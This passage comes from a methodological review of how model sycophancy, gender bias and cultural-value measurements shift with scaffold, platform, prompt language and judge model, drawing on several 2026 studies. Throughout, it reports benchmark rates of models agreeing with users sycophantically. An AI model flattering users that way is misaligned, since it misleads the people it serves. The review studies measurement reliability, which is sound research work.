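Small technical choices can matter as much as wording. Noël implemented the probe in 12 ways that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to count blank tokens. Implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, the invisible line-ending characters in the prompt file changed the sign of a main result.

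### One safety score, or sycophancy alone

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras crossed models with entire benchmarks. Six models took tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal, which produced 60,112 scored responses. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers.

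The benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance in single pass-or-fail results, and the configuration (direct or one of the scaffolds) for 0.5%. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for 1.9%, and the configuration-by-benchmark interaction for 1.5%. The benchmark's share largely reflects differences in difficulty. Models answering directly passed 90.8% of the bias items and 33.8% of the sycophancy items.

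For a composite safety score over the four benchmarks, G was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879). Gringras concludes that such a score can't justify a decision to deploy a model, but doesn't claim that the true coefficient is zero.

If all the error comes from the choice of benchmarks and shrinks in proportion to their number, raising the coefficient from 0.251 with four benchmarks to 0.80 would take roughly 48 benchmarks. At the top of the coefficient's interval, three would be enough, and at the bottom no number would be. The study is too small to determine how many benchmarks a composite needs.

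A low composite coefficient also doesn't imply that any single disposition is hard to measure. The four benchmarks test different things, and a model that resists flattery may still refuse harmless requests. The sycophancy results look quite different on their own. The table shows the percentage of responses that resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
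|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro is absent because its 2,000 sycophancy responses turned out to have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus by 16.8 points and raised Llama by 18.8. An analysis of variance on these twenty percentages gives a model component of about 117 and an interaction component of about 43. A single configuration chosen at random from ones like these would have a coefficient of 117/(117 + 43) = 0.73. Without map-reduce, the coefficient would be 0.97.

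In this table, most of the variation in sycophancy belongs to the model. Including map-reduce in the claim's range makes more difference than changing the number of configurations averaged. These figures come from five models, with the 500 test items and their multiple-choice format treated as fixed.

Gringras gave five models 70 sycophancy items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 57.1% in multiple-choice form to 60.0% in open-ended form for GPT-5.2, and from 42.1% to 75.0% for Opus, so the best model depends on the format. The average rise was 19.6 points. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring. On the bias items, the models' scores were closer together in open-ended form (97.5% to 100%) than in multiple-choice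 form (90.0% to 96.7%).

Another concern is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. He reports that excluding Opus shrinks the average loss of safety under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but he still wants another team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

### Which numbers transfer

The crossed studies all found that the ranking of models can change when the prompt, instrument, format or scaffold changes. The preference and probe studies also found that repeating the same prompts is a poor use of additional calls. In Hung's data, the instrument-dependent part of the model-specific signal is seven times as large as the stable part. In Noël's main analysis, the interaction between model and framing is more than 40 times as large as the model component.

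Noël then repeated his analysis on two more model families, using six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. The value in the first row below differs slightly from the earlier 0.018 because he recalculated it for consistency with the other rows.

| Models | Model's share of variance | Eρ², one framing | Framing interaction ÷ item interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
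| OLMo-2 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

In every family, the correlation with size is positive in some cases and negative in others, and the framing interaction is always larger than the item interaction. But the coefficient varies between families by a factor of more than 20. The measured components imply that ten framings would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80 in OLMo-2, while Qwen2.5 would need nearly 190. Noël doesn't treat the differences between families as a finding because each family has so few models.

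The choice of models can also raise a coefficient without improving the measurement. In a separate analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families on one framing was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640, which would suggest that five framings were enough. All three SmolLM2 models have fewer than two billion parameters, so the families now differed in size, which made them easier to rank. Noël reports the higher figure only as a warning.

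None of the studies compares successive versions of one assistant. Hung's study comes closest with Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3, which started from the same base weights and received different further training. Their preference profiles correlate at only 0.05, but this may mostly reflect noise, because only 37.1% of Hermes's responses were usable and its profile doesn't correlate above 0.26 with that of any other model. If the figure were reliable, it would suggest that further training can replace almost the whole profile.

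## Does a finding on one platform carry over to another?

Researchers usually test language models through an API, where a program can send thousands of prompts. Most people use the same models through an app or a website. Platform is therefore a facet, like the prompts and instruments in the crossed studies, but researchers rarely vary it. If they find that an update made a model more flattering, the change may exist only on the platform they tested.

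### What lies between the weights and the user

A message typed into a chat product passes through several layers of software before it reaches the weights, and the response passes through more on the way back. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the chat interface and the API for seven systems. They list nine layers at which the two can differ:

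| Layer | What can differ in the chat product | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Changes to the text before it is sent | Sent identical plain text |
| Account and routing | Subscription plan, hidden experiments on users, choice of model | Fixed the plan and visible settings |
| User context | Memory, custom instructions, earlier turns | Switched these off |
| Provider's instructions | Hidden system prompt | Imitated it with publicly circulating copies |
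| Inference settings | Defaults for randomness and reasoning | Varied them through the API |
| Serving | Caching, batching, server load | Sent requests at the same time |
| Weights | Version behind the displayed name | Matched the names as closely as possible |
| Tools | Automatic web search and other tools | Disabled them where possible |
| Output processing | Filters and formatting | Removed the formatting |

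An outside tester can fully control only a few of these layers. She can imitate the hidden instructions and settings, but she can't confirm that she has matched them. She can't see the routing, the serving or the weights at all, and a claim about a durable change is a claim about the weights. The researchers in this study didn't fully control even the tools. They couldn't disable Gemini's web search, so they asked the model not to use it.

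Switching off memory makes the comparison cleaner but removes a feature that many users have. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, asked 15 people to complete 11 psychological questionnaires and then give them to the chatbot they normally used. The correlations between each person's scores and their chatbot's ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. This is weak evidence that the chatbots had adapted to their users, because the correlations were calculated across 40 scales and would be positive whenever people and models tend to score high on the same scales and low on the same scales. Comparing each person with the other participants' chatbots would be a stricter test.

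### Seven systems, two platforms

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. For each question, their program opened a new conversation on every system and sent the prompt once all were ready, so the interface and the API received it within seconds of each other. They ran five such trials, rotating among several accounts.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). Retest agreement, the probability that two runs on one item are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface.

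The gaps between API and interface scores are small, but so are many differences between model versions. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the API scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking differ by 3.9 points. GPT-5.4 Thinking's API and interface scores differ by 5.0 points, although one test of common-sense reasoning accounts for much of that difference.

Sycophancy had the largest average gap of the nine. The test uses 100 posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses the moral situation. A model that sides with the writer both times counts as sycophantic. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model avoided this:

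| System | API | Interface | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 70.6 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 75.6 | +9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | 44.2 | +28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 66.2 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 68.1 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6 | 78.8 | +7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 66.8 | +19.0 |

GPT-5.3 Instant is the most sycophantic of the seven systems through the API and the third least sycophantic through the interface. An analysis of variance on these percentages gives variance components of about 41 for the system, 64 for the platform and 48 for their interaction. If platform is a random facet, a ranking from one platform has a generalizability coefficient of 41/(41 + 48) = 0.46, and the index of dependability is 0.27. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only seven systems and two platforms, but noise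 between runs explains very little of the interaction, since the standard errors of the gaps are all below two points.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the interface through the API. Adding an approximate system prompt lowered retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%, so the interface's hidden system prompt may explain much of the difference in consistency. But the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning made a difference in one of eight tests. These checks of randomness and reasoning used only two benchmarks, neither of which measures sycophancy, so different settings could still explain some of the sycophancy gap, as could different weights.

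"The interface" also covers more than one condition. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT and the API. With web search off, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on both of their benchmarks. One was a test of social bias on which Wang and colleagues had found ChatGPT 2.5 points more accurate. The results may differ because one team used ChatGPT without logging in and the other used Enterprise accounts, but differences this small could also come from the choice of questions. In Encarnación and colleagues' tests, turning on web search reversed the gap on one benchmark.

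### Conversations about delusions

Benchmark questions are short, and the platforms might differ more or less in a long conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* covers 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants ran half of the conversations by copying the messages into ChatGPT by hand, and ran the rest through the API.

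ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the chat product. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. ChatGPT-5 instead showed slightly more negative behaviour in the chat product than through the API.

In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5, and the ratio was larger through the API. Testing only through the API would therefore have correctly shown that the newer model behaved better, but would have overstated the improvement in the chat product. The size of that overstatement is uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and platform.

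The API results also changed over time. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The gap between platforms may therefore have been very different in August than it was in October.

The API requests in this comparison went through an additional host, OpenRouter, which forwards them to providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter in their study, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, after results obtained through it differed from those of the providers' APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

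### Grok in November and February

Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate how well current science supports a statement, from 0 to 100. The statement begins with accepted ideas about kin selection and extends them, without support, to claims that migration and mixing erode the genetic continuity of populations. Most models scored it between 15 and 40. Grok 4.1 Fast, the default model on X, gave these average ratings:

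| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 74.8 | 75.0 | +0.2 |
| Website | 71.7 | 5.5 | −66.2 |

The API results make it much less likely that xAI, Grok's developer, caused the drop by training the model to reject pseudo-science, though someone who used only the website could reasonably have concluded that. New weights could explain the drop only if xAI had replaced the old ones on the website but not in the API, under the same name. A change in the host, such as a new system prompt or filter, would look the same to a user as retraining. Scarso and colleagues don't know what changed.

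The average of 5.5 also describes the February ratings poorly, because thirteen of the fifteen were zero and the others were 40 and 42. In one run the model answered 40 and then added a zero. The researchers interpret the zeros as a breakdown, partly because Grok's reasoning modes on the same website gave average ratings of 19.0 and 33.7 with no zeros. The breakdown can't have been general, since the models still rated a correct statement about natural selection at 95 or higher on every platform. A topic-specific filter would fit these results, but so would other faults. Either way, the near-zero average isn't good evidence that Grok had become more sceptical.

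An earlier change also affected only the website. Around the start of November, Grok 4's ratings there ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. About a week later they were all between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, and that update may explain the change. But Grok 4 Fast gave exactly 70 every time through the API later that month, so xAI could instead have switched the website to a different model.

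Other models' ratings also differed between platforms, in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro's average was 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on its website, while GPT-4.1's was 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 website runs but rated it 25 every time through the API. The researchers set the API's randomness to zero but couldn't control it on the websites. That could explain why the website ratings varied more, but it's less likely to explain a consistent refusal.

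### When the endpoint may not serve the named model

Some researchers use models through resellers, often because the official API is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. An endpoint is an address that a program uses to call one advertised model. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint check, which tries to identify a model from its responses.

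On a medical exam, the endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Scores for harmful responses ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly double. Zhang and colleagues do not treat such differences as evidence that a provider substituted another model, because an unstable service can also produce them.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use a different fingerprint. They ask the official model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions to which it gives the same answer each time, even when that answer is wrong. Other models are much less likely to give the same answers. The researchers then put these questions to the reseller and count how many answers differ from the official model's.

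They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, and six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models. On one platform, answers from the endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official model's on 47.9% of questions, while the official model's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 4.3%. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices. They flagged the cheaper option on five of these platforms and the more expensive option on one. A flag doesn't establish the cause, because the fingerprint describes everything behind the endpoint, not just the weights.

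A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, the test detected this 95% of the time only when the substitute handled at least a minimum share of requests, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the models. Below that share, a researcher could be measuring a mixture of two models without knowing it. More prompts would make the scores more precise, but the scores would still describe the mixture.

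Passing the fingerprint check is limited evidence in a study of dispositions. A developer could probably train a model to flatter users more without much effect on its recall of obscure facts, and a fingerprint based on that recall might then miss the update.

### A random facet or a short list

Treating platform as a random facet assumes that the platforms are exchangeable, which is hard to argue for a developer's own products. There are only a few of them, they have different users, and people usually want to know about a particular one. With only two platforms, researchers also have to estimate the platform variance component from a single difference. They should normally treat these products as fixed and report results for each separately.

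A random facet makes more sense for the many products that companies build on a developer's API, each with its own system prompt. It also makes sense for accounts within a platform, which are fairly interchangeable. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the accounts they used.

Fixing the platforms and then averaging over them can hide the result. For the seven systems' sycophancy scores, it would raise the coefficient from 0.46 to about 0.99 for the same test items, but the average describes an assistant that nobody uses. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, provide an even clearer example. They submitted 50 patients' questions to two versions of GPT, three times on each platform, and recorded how often the response asked for more information:

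| Platform | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 54.0% | 76.7% | +22.7 |
| ChatGPT | 76.0% | 52.0% | −24.0 |

Averaged over both platforms, the rate changes only from 65% to about 64%. A researcher using the API would report that the newer version asks more questions, while ChatGPT users would see it ask fewer. The newer version also had web search and extended reasoning switched on, so the weights may not have caused either change. The medical content of the responses differed much less between platforms.

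The version-by-platform interaction is what makes such reversals possible. With H for the platform's effect and VH for its interaction with the version, V, the change on one platform is, apart from noise,

change = (V₂ − V₁) + (VH₂ − VH₁)

H cancels when versions are compared on the same platform, as the effect of a shared prompt does. If ChatGPT were always 12 points more sycophantic than the API, an API study could still measure the effect of an update correctly. The study would be wrong only if the gap differed between versions. In the Stanford data, resistance to sycophancy rose by 17.2 points from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking through the API but by only 5.0 through the interface. The average platform effect doesn't show whether the gap varies in this way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* similarly found a small average effect of scaffolds but much larger effects on particular models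 and benchmarks.

To estimate the interaction, a researcher has to run both versions on both platforms, preferably on the same days. The difference between the change on one platform and the change on the other includes the errors of four averages, one for each version on each platform. In the invented flattery study, twenty shared prompts gave each change a standard error of 0.28 points. If the errors on the two platforms are independent, the difference between the changes has a standard error of 0.40, and reducing it to 0.28 would take forty prompts. If the changes are in opposite directions and differ by more than this error can explain, the researcher has a separate finding for each platform and no durable change across both.

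## Do the language of the prompt and the choice of rater change the result?

The invented flattery study used prompts in one language and one scoring rule, so its results could depend on either. If a researcher tests an assistant in English with a single model as the rater and finds more flattery after an update, the researcher doesn't know whether Hindi speakers will see it too, or whether another rater would agree. The language and rater facets are also hard to separate, because a rater who scores Hindi responses has to read Hindi.

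### Eight models in five languages

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to say who usually performs each of 22 roles, such as cook, engineer or carer for the elderly. They also had the models write scripts and stories about a person in each role. They scored every answer and every protagonist from −2 (male) to +2 (female).

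The average scores for the five prompt languages had a standard deviation of 0.50, while those for the eight models had one of 0.11. In terms of variance, the languages differed about 20 times as much as the models. The table shows the average for each combination of language and country:

| Country named in the prompt | English prompt | Local-language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| India | −0.02 | −1.15 (Hindi) |
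| Kenya | +0.01 | −0.38 (Swahili) |
| Nigeria | +0.02 | −0.65 (Yoruba), +0.05 (Hausa) |
| United States | +0.03 | |

Each local language appears with only one country, so comparing Hindi with Swahili also compares India with Kenya. But in the English column, changing the country moved the average by at most 0.05, whereas changing from English to Hindi for the same country moved it by 1.13. The country can't explain much of the difference unless it matters only in the local languages.

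A language effect, like the effect of a shared prompt, doesn't change the models' ranking if it shifts them all equally. That may be roughly what happened, since all six models tested in Hindi, and all six in Yoruba, shifted towards men when they wrote stories instead of answering directly. We can't tell from the published standard deviations, because they don't include the interaction between model and language. Three of the eight models are also specialised for particular languages and are listed only under those languages, so differences between models can't be fully separated from differences between languages.

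The full language effect matters for a claim about level, such as "this model has little gender bias". Results from Hindi prompts would have contradicted that claim, even though results from English prompts alone would have supported it.

### Cultural values and capability

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. For each model and question, they measured the standard deviation of the answers across ten random seeds with one prompt, and across 30 versions of the system prompt. They divided the sum of the two by the standard deviation between models. This ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models.

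The ratio describes a single response, so it is less damning than it sounds. If it were exactly 1 and all the noise came from the system prompt, the generalizability coefficient would be 0.50 for one response but 0.97 for an average over 30 versions of that prompt. The ratio also includes shifts that all the models share, which don't affect their ranking.

But every prompt was in English, so the 0.97 would apply only to English prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic, might have answered the question about national pride if asked in Arabic. It refused every time in English, so the researchers couldn't place it on their map of cultural values.

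Studies of multilingual capability can give a very different impression. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On the language-understanding benchmarks, model identity accounted for 66.7% of the variance in scores and language for only 1.5%. On the reasoning benchmarks, model identity accounted for 12.7% and the interaction between model and benchmark for 46.3%.

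The 1.5% is what remained after the researchers accounted for features of each language, such as its script, family and amount of digital text. Before that adjustment, languages had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on understanding and 9 on reasoning, compared with about 15 and 6 for models. These figures come from different versions of the statistical analysis, so the comparison is rough, but languages seem to differ more than models on reasoning.

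The interaction between model and language accounted for 6.9% of the variance on understanding and 9.4% on reasoning. If averaging removed every other source of error, a ranking of models in one language would have a coefficient of at most 66.7/(66.7 + 6.9) = 0.91 on understanding and 12.7/(12.7 + 9.4) = 0.57 on reasoning. The adjustment hides some further interaction, so the true coefficients are probably lower.

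The 66.7% is a poor guide to dispositions. Unlike a question about who usually cooks, benchmark questions have a right answer that is meant to be the same in every language. Given that and the range of model sizes, from about 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, it isn't surprising that the same models did well in most languages.

### What a translated prompt changes

Researchers who attribute a difference to language assume *translation equivalence*, meaning that the two versions of a prompt mean the same thing. The gender study shows that this assumption can fail even when native speakers translate the prompts. The Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". In the published Hindi example, the word for "person" is grammatically masculine and the verb agrees with it, so the prompt itself may suggest a man. But the shift towards men was nearly as large in Yoruba, which has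 no grammatical gender, so grammatical gender can't be the whole explanation. The Hausa example is a request for a story about several Nigerians working as doctors, while the Swahili one is about a single Kenyan. Hausa was the only local language with no additional shift towards men, and the plural may be part of the reason.

The researchers also translated the story prompts in full, but in the direct questions they translated only the role and left the instructions and answer options in English. Changing from English to Hindi raised the male share from 47% to 51% in direct answers and from 51% to 84% in stories. Some of the difference between these two increases could reflect how much of each prompt was in Hindi.

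Wording within a language can matter as much as the choice of language. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid refusals, and this was the noisiest of their ten questions. When they restored the survey's wording, which asks how important God is, the question ranked sixth for noise.

If each prompt has only one translation, the translator's choices are a hidden facet, and researchers can't separate the effect of those choices from the effect of the language. A second, independent translation lets researchers estimate how much the responses depend on the translator. If two Hindi versions of a prompt produce responses as different as the Hindi and English versions do, the difference between Hindi and English is very little evidence that the language itself changes the responses.

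Even a perfect translation of the prompt can change the scores, because the model has probably seen less text in the new language. The model will also usually respond in that language, so the rater has to work in it too. Whether these effects count as error depends on the claim. If the claim is about what Hindi speakers experience, the model's weaker Hindi is part of what the researcher wants to measure, but a rater's weaker Hindi is a source of error.

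### Severity, interaction and noise

A rater can distort scores in several ways. *Severity* is a tendency to score everything low; leniency is the opposite. A *rater-by-model interaction* occurs when a rater is harsher on some models than on others, perhaps because of their style. *Repeated-call noise* is the variation in scores when a model used as a rater scores the same response more than once under the same conditions.

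When one rater scores every model, the rater's severity cancels out in comparisons between models. The interaction between rater and model doesn't, even if the same rater scores the responses many times. *Safety Under Scaffolding* may contain an example of this, since a different model best resisted sycophancy when the format and the scoring method both changed.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured leniency directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which of ten facts each of 180 short answers contained. Zhu had constructed the answers, so knew the correct verdicts. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent facts and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, which made its scores out of ten 0.46 points too high on average.

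Researchers rarely have correct verdicts, so they may use an ordinary reliability coefficient instead. KR-20, a classical coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed from each other. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, making the answers more varied raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

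The two values are so close partly by luck. The judge's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, and scattering them at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. No coefficient of this kind could have isolated the judge's effect, because with only one judge and one instruction, the judge is a hidden facet and its errors are included in the components for the answers, the facts and the residual.

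### Fifty trials with the same judge

The obvious remedy for an inconsistent judge is to have it score everything again. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two responses to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task. The median across tasks was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so verdicts were fairly stable on most tasks and almost evenly split on a few. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and judges would probably be more consistent when one response is clearly better.

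The order of the two responses varied at random across these trials, so they aren't strict replicates. The 13.6% includes any preference for the response that came first, as well as noise between calls.

A majority vote over 11 trials matched the vote over all 50 with 95% probability, on average, so the vote was stable but not necessarily correct. The two judges agreed on only 76% of tasks (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.51). Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, which more trials with the original wording would not have revealed.

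One instruction might ask a judge to "rate how flattering this response is", while another asks how far it praises the user beyond what the work deserves. Warm praise for an excellent poem could score high under the first wording and low under the second. A judge might still give the same score every time under each wording, and so would appear perfectly reliable when rescoring with either. In an earlier pilot by Zhu, a judge scored 20 answers on two occasions and gave each answer the same score both times, giving a coefficient of 1.000.

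Rating every response under each of several wordings of the instruction solves this problem. In Zhu's simulation of a judge that is perfectly consistent under each wording, the index of dependability for a single wording averaged 0.865 instead of 1. But each simulated study used only three wordings, and 90% of the studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99, so three wordings are enough to detect that the instruction matters but too few to establish how much.

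In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of responses under 48 wordings, in both orders, with four calls for each combination. At temperature 1, two calls with the same wording and order disagreed about 35% of the time. At temperature 0, this fell to 0.6%, but the variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

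If a judge picks one response 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, its verdicts depend slightly on the wording and vary a lot between repeated calls. Lowering the temperature can make it always pick that response under the first wording and never under the second, so that repeated calls with the same wording agree perfectly but the verdict depends entirely on the wording.

Lowering the temperature still improved agreement between calls with different wordings, from 57% to 71%. But a researcher who only repeated one instruction would have seen agreement above 99%. Feng and colleagues also had to remove call noise from their estimates, which would otherwise have been too high, just as the variance of model averages overstates the model component in a G study. Without this correction, the wording estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures, which hid the increase.

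### Raters that are more generous in some languages

A rater's severity can depend on the language it reads. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same instructions and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were language models that scored responses with a written rubric. The other four were *reward models*. Developers train these to give each response a numerical score, and often use them to train other models.

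The rubric-based judges' average scores on a five-point scale differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. Among the reward models, the correlation between a language's average score and its share of web text was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to receive higher scores.

The usual check on these evaluators is whether they prefer the better of two responses. They often did so more than 90% of the time, because a bonus for Hindi is added to both Hindi responses and doesn't change which one scores higher. When the researchers accepted every response above a fixed score, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One response that uncritically accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian,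 so only the Ukrainian version passed.

The content was the same in every language, so apart from effects of translation, these differences come from the raters. In an ordinary study the responses differ too, and a language effect may really be a rater effect. Suppose an assistant becomes popular in India after an update, and the later sample contains more Hindi conversations. If the rater gives higher flattery scores in Hindi, average flattery will rise even if the assistant behaves exactly as before. (The raters in this study scored quality, so a flattery rater might instead be harsher or more lenient in Hindi.)

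The researchers also translated the rubric for the rubric-based judges, so the language of the instruction changed along with the language of the response. The translated rubric can't be the only cause of the score differences between languages, because the reward models received no rubric and showed a clearer pattern. Adding a second judge might not expose the problem, since the evaluators largely agreed about which languages scored highest and lowest. Subtracting a fixed amount for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Some of the remaining gap comes from an interaction between language and item, which accounted for 18.8% of the variance in centred scores.

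The gender study has the same difficulty. When Kazemi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen 3 32B as the judge of direct answers, the average shift towards men in stories shrank from 0.72 to 0.42 points. A third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini for 77% to 80% of answers to English prompts, but only 68% in Hausa and 64% in Yoruba. The judges still agreed on the direction at least 93% of the time.

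Two people also checked the gender of the protagonist in 160 stories. GPT-4o-mini matched them in 69 of the 71 cases where both had settled on a gender, but the two people were reading English translations. Yoruba and Swahili pronouns don't indicate gender, so a translator may have had to choose between "he" and "she". If the translations and GPT-4o-mini both defaulted to men, the human and model ratings would agree, but part of the effect in these languages would come from the raters.

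### A design that separates language from rater

A researcher can separate the two effects by translating the responses as well as the prompts. Every response then reaches the rater both in the language in which the model wrote it and in the other language. Suppose the average flattery scores for one version are as follows:

| | Rater reads English | Rater reads Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote in English | 3.0 | 3.4 |
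| Model wrote in Hindi | 3.1 | 3.7 |

An ordinary study would see only the 3.0 and the 3.7 and report that the model is 0.7 points more flattering in Hindi. The other two cells divide this difference:

effect of writing in Hindi = (3.1 + 3.7)/2 − (3.0 + 3.4)/2 = 0.2

effect of reading Hindi = (3.4 + 3.7)/2 − (3.0 + 3.1)/2 = 0.5

Most of the apparent language effect comes from the rater. Translated responses also score 0.1 points lower than originals on average (3.25 compared with 3.35), but each average in the two calculations contains one original and one translated cell, so this difference cancels out. However, if translation into Hindi added politeness and translation into English removed it, the reading effect would look too large and the writing effect too small.

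A small version of this design could use 20 prompts, half written first in English and half in Hindi, each translated into the other language. The old and new versions of the assistant respond once to each prompt in each language, which gives 80 responses, or 160 texts after translation. Two judges from different developers score every text under two wordings of the instruction, twice each, for a total of 1,280 scores. The instruction is always in English, whatever the language of the text. Bilingual people should score a subset, in case both judges share a bias.

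When a study has only two languages and two judges, the researcher should treat both as fixed and compare them directly instead of estimating variance components. Comparing the judges shows whether one is more severe than the other, comparing the wordings shows how much the instruction matters, and the repeated calls provide an estimate of the noise.

To test for a change, the researcher subtracts the old version's table from the new version's. If flattery rises by about the same amount in all four cells, for both judges and both wordings, the increase is unlikely to come from how the judges read one language. If it rises only when the judges read Hindi, including in responses the model wrote in English, the more likely explanation is that the judges, or the translations, handle the new version's style differently in Hindi. If it rises only in responses written in Hindi, whichever language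 the judges read, that suggests the update changed the assistant's behaviour in Hindi but not in English.

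## Do different methods agree about the same trait in a model?

In an early study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires about the same five personality traits, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They compared the scores in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In large models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), scores from the two questionnaires agreed closely for each trait.

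A correlation requires scores that vary, and one model with one prompt gives only one score per trait. The researchers therefore put a short biography before every item, such as one about someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, and told the model to answer accordingly. Fifty biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the response scale made 1,250 combinations. The researchers treated each combination as one respondent and used it with both questionnaires, so every model had its own correlation matrix.

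The table shows the average correlation between the two measures of the same trait, and how far it exceeds the average correlation between different traits (ignoring signs). The researchers wanted a difference of at least 0.40.

| Model | Same trait | Difference from other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
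| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
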